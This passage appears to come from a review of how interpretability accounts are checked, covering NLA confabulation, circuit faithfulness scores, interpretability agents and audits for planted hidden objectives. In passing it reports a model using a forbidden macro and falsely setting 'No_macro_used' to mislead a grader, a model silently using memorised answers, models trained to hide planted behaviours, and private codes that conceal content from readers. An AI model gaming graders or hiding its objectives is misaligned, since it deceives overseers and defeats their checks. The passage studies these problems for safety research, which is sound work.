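NLA descriptions regularly contain confabulations, fluent claims that their source doesn't support. The description that correctly mentioned a rabbit also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To find out how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text that the target model had read. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the share of true claims depended on how specific they were:

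| Kind of claim | Example | True |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

A description usually makes several claims. If it made one claim about the theme and three about details, and each was true or false independently of the others, all four would be true less than 1% of the time. False claims were usually related to the text, which makes them harder to notice. For example, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, when the text discussed Korean historical records but didn't mention the chronicle.

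The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from training NLAs for three smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. An index combining the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted.

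The two teams used different target models and different AI judges, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Lek and colleagues' standard is also strict in one way, because a claim about what the model will write next could be correct and still have no support in the text so far.

But many of the errors are plain mistakes. One source text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Some of the surnames resemble Grizzell, so they may still have carried some information about the activation.

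These descriptions were still useful. Given only the description, an AI judge could pick the true continuation of the source text from ten options at least 96% of the time for all four released NLAs. This makes confabulation a particular problem for reviewers, who may start to trust a description's details after it has helped with several questions.

### Good reconstructions from false sentences

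Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much an NLA depends on true descriptions in its warm start, in a study that Lek and colleagues cite. They asked Claude to write false statements related to each snippet instead of sincere guesses. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on these descriptions and another on ordinary ones:

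| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if it is true of the text, with partial credit. The NLA that began with false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the other NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A reviewer who knew only the two FVEs would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful NLA.

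This may be partly because the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true details. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. The false statements also tended to stay close to the right subject, and a reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which activations.

In another, more encouraging experiment, they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description in the warm start, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 rounds. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removes useless statements, but it can keep false ones that help the reconstructor. These results all come from one small model, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often.

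Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. He changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and recorded how far the reconstruction score fell:

dependence on claim *c* = score(description) − score(description with *c* changed)

In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in the explanations. The real share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanations had little effect on reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score reflects an explanation's gist and not its specific facts. Simple classifiers were also much worse at recovering specific facts from the activations than at recovering the gist, so the verbalizer may invent details partly because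 the activation doesn't contain them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between reconstruction and truth in the Opus 4.6 NLA. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting relevant false claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the pattern held only on average, and they call the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

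Dingeto also found a more extreme failure in small artificial systems where he knew the exact content of every activation. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the descriptions were false but the reconstructor had learned to decode them. A separately trained reconstructor could not decode them. There is little sign of this in the Claude NLAs so far, since shuffling, paraphrasing or translating their descriptions reduced FVE only slightly.

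### Identifying a state without explaining it

All these error rates are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check against it. The important claims in a mechanistic explanation are about the model's processing, such as what a state is for or why it led to an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not extend their error rates to such claims.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't confirm claims about processing, even in principle. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part explains what the state does, but deleting it might not change the reconstruction. One could even replace it with a false explanation, such as that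 the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the reconstructor still produces a similar activation, the score will be about the same.

The paper compares this to a police line-up. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, but the description doesn't show what the suspect did on the night of the crime.

Their argument also applies when every word of an explanation is true. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, and an idealised reconstructor might treat them alike, but only the first suggests how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin. The reconstruction score doesn't test the role of the Texas step, whereas the Dallas study tested it directly by replacing Texas with California.

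One objection is that explanatory words sometimes affect the reconstruction. For example, changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the reconstructed activation enough to change Opus 4.6's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence in this case came from steering the model and watching its output. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for any other word that led to the same activation. Even the steering doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

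Their argument shows that a good reconstruction doesn't prove an explanation of the model's processing, but it leaves open whether reconstruction is weaker evidence for one. Well-reconstructed descriptions might contain true explanations more often than badly reconstructed ones, just as deleting true claims about the text harms reconstruction slightly more than deleting false ones. The deletion tests covered only claims about the text, so we don't know how much more often. Until someone measures this, a reviewer has no good reason to treat a high FVE as support for a claim about what a state does.

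### Where corroboration is available

Anthropic's researchers recommend reading NLA text for themes rather than literally, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming findings by other methods. The first two recommendations have some support, since themes were true more often than details, and recurring claims more often than isolated ones.

Recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the descriptions aren't independent: the same verbalizer generated them all, from activations that share most of their context. More than a third of claims about themes were false, even for the Opus 4.6 NLA.

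Corroboration is the more important advice, but how far a reviewer can follow it depends on the claim:

| What the claim is about | Example | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| The input text | The prompt contains a certain phrase | Read the prompt |
| The model's next output | The couplet will end with "rabbit" | Read the output, then edit the description and steer |
| The source of a behaviour | The model treats the user as a Russian speaker | Change the prompt, inspect the training data |
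| A step in a calculation | The model uses an answer it worked out earlier | Trace the circuit by another method |
| A belief or intention | The model suspects a test | Only indirect evidence |

In the fourth row's example, researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph, produced by a different method, supported this. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the graph couldn't confirm it.

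Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to corroborate explanations works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme, but they want NLAs mainly for detecting hidden objectives and strategic deception. For a model in public use, they have no planted answer to check those explanations against. For example, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the NLA's explanation, this was a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Researchers can easily see that the model used a macro and set the variable incorrectly, but its motive is much harder to verify.

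This objection is right about motives but somewhat too pessimistic about processing in general. Researchers can suppress the state that supposedly represents the grader and see whether the false variable disappears. That would show whether the state matters, even if its exact content remained uncertain. They can also use models with planted objectives to learn how often NLA text about motives is correct. And they can test whether the text helps someone predict how a model would respond to a changed prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues do with a benchmark called CHIVE. These tests don't verify a particular claim about a production model, but they would give a reviewer evidence of how reliable NLA text has been in other cases.

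Šekrst and Geld suggest using separate fields for the part of a description that identifies a state and the part that explains it, and marking every untested explanation as a hypothesis. They also suggest reporting the rate of confabulation in checkable claims alongside each description, and assuming that the rate for uncheckable claims is at least as high. Separate fields would be easy to add, and they would let a reviewer see how much of the text the FVE could support. The assumption about error rates is a prudent guess, because nobody knows whether verbalizers are better or worse at describing processing than at describing text.

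They also worry that regulators will read NLA text as a model's testimony about itself. Anthropic's announcement has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and introduces NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself", although it later explains that the text can be wrong. These studies did not test whether readers are misled. Researchers who read the full output soon come across invented quotations, which probably makes them more careful, but a regulator who sees a few well-chosen excerpts in a safety report gets no such warning.

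### Whose knowledge the text reflects

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could recognise the topic of an activation and fill in the rest from what it already knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two earlier methods for turning activations into text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

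The first test was a standard one that asks for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also got 64% when it was given only the original text and the question, without any activations. So a good score on this test doesn't show that a method has revealed anything about the target model beyond the text it was given.

For a stricter test, the researchers trained a target model on biographies of people who did not exist. If a verbalizer that had never seen the biographies could report these people's favourite foods or sports, the facts must have come from the target model. The result depended on how easy the facts were to guess:

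- When each person's attributes fitted stereotypes about their name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time.
- When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, this fell to 3%.
- When both the names and the attributes were invented, LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on all six attributes.

Li and colleagues then did the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target model on the invented people. A faithful method should have scored 0%. LIT averaged 27% over the six attributes, about the same as the 24% it scored when both models had been trained on the facts. Each attribute had ten or fewer possible answers in this part of the study, so lucky guesses account for some of both scores. Still, LIT's answers evidently did not depend on whether the target model had learned the facts.

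The comparison is harsh on LIT because the activations may not have held the information in an accessible form. When both models had learned the facts, a simple classifier that read the activations directly did no better than LIT. The models were also small, and Li and colleagues did not test NLAs.

NLAs differ from these methods because they train on reconstruction, which rewards the verbalizer for using the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence that this helps. They applied NLAs to the difference in activations between an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word for most of the models. An NLA made for the original model presumably could not have obtained the word any other way.

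In the audit with the planted objective, by contrast, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model. Its weights already contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study, so when it was given an activation about chocolate in a recipe, that knowledge may have come from the verbalizer rather than the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the target model has the same knowledge. But someone who wants to explain why the model added chocolate needs to know whether the activation contained the idea of biased reward models and whether it affected the recipe, and the NLA's text isn't enough to determine either.

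### Flow-NLA and training the target model

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the loss. Ordinary NLA training asks the reconstructor for a single best guess, and a description can contain real information without improving that guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that narrows it to "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But right and left cancel out, so their average is still zero. For activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest expected error is

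2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. The error is therefore 2 with or without the word "horizontal", and the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy version of the activation:

noisy *h* = *ah* + *bε*, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

Here *ε* is random noise, and *a* and *b* set how much of the signal remains. The reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy activation lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" now makes right the better answer. The verbalizer's reward adds up how much its description helps across many noise levels.

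Flow-NLA reduced confabulation for all three target models:

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Accuracy at classifying the source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary NLA | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary NLA | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
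| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary NLA | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before for classifying the source text, but slightly less useful for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a prompt. This is progress, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The new reward still depends on the activation, not on whether the description is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the source supports the description or that the description is faithful to the model's mechanism. The remaining errors could be harder to spot because Flow-NLA makes the descriptions more readable and more often correct.

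Dingeto's method, RECAP, instead trains the target model to keep chosen information in a form that a simple classifier can read from its activations. Reviewers can then check the verbalizer's text against the classifier's output. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, the classifier separated true claims from false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the classifier still caught most of them (0.95). RECAP gives reviewers an independent check that NLAs otherwise lack, but only for information that developers chose in advance. It would therefore not cover unexpected motives, which are what auditors most hope NLAs will reveal.

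## Checking an account by experiment instead of by reading

A reviewer can rerun the experiments behind an account instead of relying on how well it reads. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried this on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. They built a reviewing agent that works through a checklist, runs the code and tests the findings on new models or data. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project to go through the same checklist.

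The agent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, and 51 they had missed. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. In one, an AI researcher had computed the main score for its circuit on only some of the examples, and a rerun gave 0.72 instead of 0.66.

Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% when the agent could read only the report, or could see the code but not run it. These restricted reviewers marked too many checks as failed, presumably because they couldn't confirm the claims, so the result doesn't show that a plausible account misled them. But Cai, Wang and colleagues found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) that plausible explanations made 12 of 14 AI judges more willing to accept answers to questions about images. On average, there was no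 clear change in how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones.

The figure of 51 extra problems calls for some caution because the experts were three of the paper's own authors, only one of them checked each project, and the agent counted a check as failed if any of its three runs failed. Rerunning code also can't show that an account interprets its results correctly. For example, the "Donkey Kong transistor" experiment would reproduce perfectly, but the interpretation would still be wrong.

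### Circuit explanations written by AI agents

AI agents can also write the explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that researchers had already described in print. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. The agent studied one component at a time, proposing three to five hypotheses, testing them with experiments and revising them. It then grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

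Haklay and colleagues found several reasons not to trust a test that grades such an agent by comparing its explanations with the published ones. The agent had looked competitive on that test.

Some of the published explanations are doubtful. Researchers had called one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

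Claude also remembered at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, along with their roles. It never mentioned during its analysis that it remembered the circuit, and it mostly used its own wording, so readers would probably not have noticed.

To see whether Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude was using the evidence. Smaller proportions made little difference, either because Claude could still see the pattern or because it remembered the answer.

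Comparing final answers also does not test how the agent reached them. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go, scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head looks, then separately those that determine what it passes on, and average the two changes:

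distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (change from swapping where they look + change from swapping what they pass on)

They then score how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group:

score = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The average score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that heads resemble their own group more than any other.

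| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking what is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

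The agent always did better than random grouping, and its best run sometimes beat the published groups. But the score reflects only whether heads belong together, so a group could score perfectly with the wrong description. An agent that had memorised the published groups would also score well.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small models with known mechanisms. Earlier researchers had made these models by turning short programs into networks, then retraining the networks to look more natural. In one model, a component marks every "x" in a sequence, and another averages the marks to give the fraction of x's so far. Altogether the models have 163 components to explain.

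Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention to test it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times in total. They ran it with four different language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right role from five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
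| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Worked out the model's overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time, so the first row is less impressive than it looks.

The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters gave the three proprietary models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for whether their hypotheses followed from their observations. Plans for testing the hypotheses averaged 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. GPT-5.4 had the highest-rated plans, but almost half of its code failed. Newer models probably write more reliable code, but that wouldn't fix a plan that tests the wrong thing. For example, one hypothesis was that a component detected spam by combining information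 from earlier words, but the planned test didn't check whether the component combined information. A reviewer who reads that an agent "validated" an account should ask which of the account's claims the intervention tested.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the models to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It ran a causal intervention in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the model in the other 4. It still worked out the overall task in 77% of cases, the same rate as HyVE, but its descriptions of components were worse. So a correct summary of what a model does doesn't show that the agent tested how the model does it.

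Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. When the researchers tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the small models, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer only because the component's activity was correlated with the answer.

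### Predicting what would change a model's answer

The mechanism behind an ordinary model's behaviour isn't known, so a reviewer can't check an explanation against it. The reviewer can still test whether the explanation helps someone predict how the model would respond to a different prompt, which researchers call counterfactual prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to run such tests on behaviour that nobody planted (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026).

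In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently caused the mistake.

CHIVE finds and investigates such cases in four steps:

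1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. It investigates the cause with about 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changed.
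4. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, and the researchers discard weak investigations.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably partly wrong. They turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15, and leave out results in between. The false claims are plausible too, since the investigator thought they were worth testing.

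The predictors in this study were AI agents, not people. Each one read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an NLA, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations in plain English. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

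| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA's text made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions much worse. The tools did influence the predictions. With the NLA, Opus became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

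The NLA's text usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never stated that one caused the other. An AI judge found such a statement for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). The predictor had to guess at causes based on which ideas appeared near each other.

Such guesses can go wrong even when the text is reasonable. In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of a different tool. The NLA's text around that name was about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA's text, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and got the answer right.

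This is good evidence that text from these tools shouldn't by itself make a reviewer more confident about what caused a behaviour, though it doesn't show that the text is false. The claims were about edits to prompts, so the study didn't directly test accounts of internal parts. Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude interventions, because a predictor that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Human specialists might also learn more from the tools than these agents did.

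The researchers separately trained models to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to predictors of different strengths. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The strong predictors could already do well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose. The same could be true of human specialists, although nobody has tested this.

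### Why the same tools help with planted behaviour

These results seem to conflict with the audit in which agents with an NLA were more likely to discover a model's planted objective, but Karvonen and colleagues have a convincing explanation. Training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves ideas in its activations that have no connection to the conversation. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for a word that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the prompt. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually already in the prompt, together with many other things, so nothing stands out and the auditor needs to know which part of the prompt mattered.

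How researchers plant a behaviour also matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They taught half of the models their behaviour through documents that described it, and the other half through conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained every model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses.

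Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the models trained on documents, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. This may be because the documents state the behaviour in words, which the tools can detect. Success in such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a tool would find a problem that arose in ordinary training.

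In the most successful method, a helper model wrote many different openings for the target model to continue, and the agent read the results without looking inside the target. The agent found the behaviour in 58.0% of attempts this way, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the target. Some other tools produced useful evidence, but the agent called them too rarely, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

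Anthropic's researchers recommend NLAs as a source of hypotheses, and these prediction tests don't measure how well NLAs serve that purpose. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the hypotheses from four published NLA case studies were fairly easy to guess. They described each behaviour, such as answering English prompts in Russian, to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to NLAs, because people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions.

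### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Reviewers usually need an account in order to decide something, such as whether to publish a paper or release a model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves such a decision. Their starting point is the value of information, which is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with a signal than without it:

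value = (expected result of the best decision after seeing the signal) − (expected result of the best decision without it)

In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject each one, and only the share of right decisions matters. Since 400 are correct, the best policy without any information about individual accounts is to reject them all, which is right 60% of the time. The test is passed by 90% of correct accounts and 20% of incorrect ones. If the reviewer accepts only the accounts that pass, 84% of the decisions are right, an improvement of 24 percentage points.

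Knowing that an account is fluent doesn't improve the reviewer's decisions here. A fluent account has a 43% chance of being correct, so the reviewer should still reject it, and the share of right decisions stays at 60%.

Guo and colleagues distinguish three measures. The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the available information. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is how much people improve when they get the explanation.

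They also prove that an ideal reasoner who has a model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation can help only someone who can't work everything out alone, which includes every human reviewer. But the proof assumes a fixed model. When the question is what kind of model it is, information from inside the model can be new even to an ideal reasoner.

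Their example from interpretability is a question of this kind. They trained two models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. The decision-maker saw between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder and had to say which model they came from. Three features contained almost all the useful information, but accuracy didn't rise with one or two features, and rose by only 2 points with three and 4 points with five.

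Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, to simulate the decision-makers. Their result shows that a reader can miss an answer that the explanation contains, but not how often human auditors do.

They did use human data from an older experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Accuracy rose by 10 points when heatmaps highlighted the words a model had relied on, and by 7 when they highlighted random words. The confidence intervals overlap, so the correct heatmaps may have been no better than the random ones. Better decisions are therefore not enough to show that an explanation is correct, as the imaginary system that highlighted punctuation marks suggested.

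### Circuits that score well and behave worse

Reviewers of circuits often have a number to go by. Researchers keep the circuit running, replace the signals from the rest of the model and measure how closely the output still matches the original. They call this score faithfulness, but it measures only whether the output survives, not whether the account gives each part its real role. The replacement signals may come from another prompt, or be averages or zeros. A common version of the score is

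*F* = −average KL(model's output probabilities, circuit's output probabilities)

so the highest possible score is 0, for a circuit that matches the model exactly.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this score with a simpler test, which measures how often a circuit gives the right kind of answer on new prompts. For most tasks, that means the model's own answer. They took pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

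These mistakes were usually small when researchers replaced signals with ones from other prompts. The circuit with the better score did worse by an average of 1 to 2 points. The mistakes could be much larger when researchers replaced signals with zeros. Geng and colleagues made circuits for comparing years by swapping parts of a published circuit for parts outside it. With zeros, the score ranked 53% of pairs of these circuits wrongly, and the circuit with the better score did worse by an average of 26 points.

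Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, because the components in the circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model and may behave differently without it. They selected 100 wrong rankings and found that restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the rankings.

That supports their explanation, but less strongly than it might seem from the number. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so luck could have helped, although a set also had to work on separate prompts. Their test of behaviour is subject to the same problem, because it also runs each circuit with replaced signals. Some of the disagreement may arise because matching all of the model's probabilities is different from matching its top answer. A reviewer can still conclude that a slightly higher score is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another, and should check what replaced the missing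 signals.

An average score can also hide failures on important cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On the Mary and John task, when average values replaced the missing signals, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2 Small's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The well-known circuit that researchers had found by hand reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

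Because the model is rarely wrong, a circuit can match it well on average without explaining its errors. In one set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, so a circuit that always gave the right answer would match it 99.1% of the time and explain none of its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that the hand-made circuit had left out. Restoring some of them at particular word positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. The expanded circuit reproduced about 137 more errors and about 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement hardly changed. Random additions of a similar size did less well, which suggests that the restored heads contribute to the mistakes.

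Not every circuit has this problem. One automatically discovered circuit for completing code documentation reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Because safety reviewers usually want to know why a model fails, an account should still report what share of the model's errors its circuit reproduces.

### What would falsify a mechanistic claim

An intervention can change a model's output for reasons that have nothing to do with the claim it is supposed to test. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore proposes that every positive result should come with a control that keeps everything as similar as possible but removes the specific thing the claim is about. The evidence for the claim is what remains:

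specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

The test case was a hint. Eftekharizadeh told language models that an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer, which made three of them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give it. The models then had to explain their answers. In three of the four models tested, the explanation gave the hint as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases. A model could still be using the hint internally while it writes the explanation, and interpretability researchers have several ways of looking for that:

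| Evidence that the model uses the hint | Another possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for any fluent text | Equally important components of the same kind |
| Activations copied from the answer stage change the explanation | Any foreign activations would do so | Activations from a different hint, or from no hint |
| A direction in the activations reveals which hint the model saw | The model represents the hint but doesn't use it | A direction fitted to shuffled hint labels |

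All three kinds of evidence looked good at first, but none held up against its control in the three main models. In the most striking case, editing the direction for the hint had a clearly larger effect than editing a random direction with similar geometry, and many reviewers would probably have accepted that as proof. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of it did not depend on which hint the model had seen. Like the tests on random networks, this control shows how much of a result the method would produce even if the explanation were wrong.

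A claim can fail a control and still be true, because the model might use the hint through some other route. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that these tests haven't established the claim. Passing a control isn't proof either, since something else might explain the result. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real edits and the control edits differed in size, which might be why. Eftekharizadeh also settled on each test before looking at the final data, to avoid searching for one that worked after a failure.

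The Texas experiment does fairly well by this standard. Almost any large disturbance might have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from saying "Austin", but very few would have made it say "Sacramento". The evidence from suppressing "say a capital" is weaker on its own. It would be more convincing if Haiku still named a capital when researchers suppressed equally active features with an unrelated label.

### A study of reviewers

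These checks test accounts, not how well specialists tell correct accounts from incorrect ones. To measure that, researchers could run the missing experiment on models with known mechanisms, such as the 84 that Khan and colleagues used.

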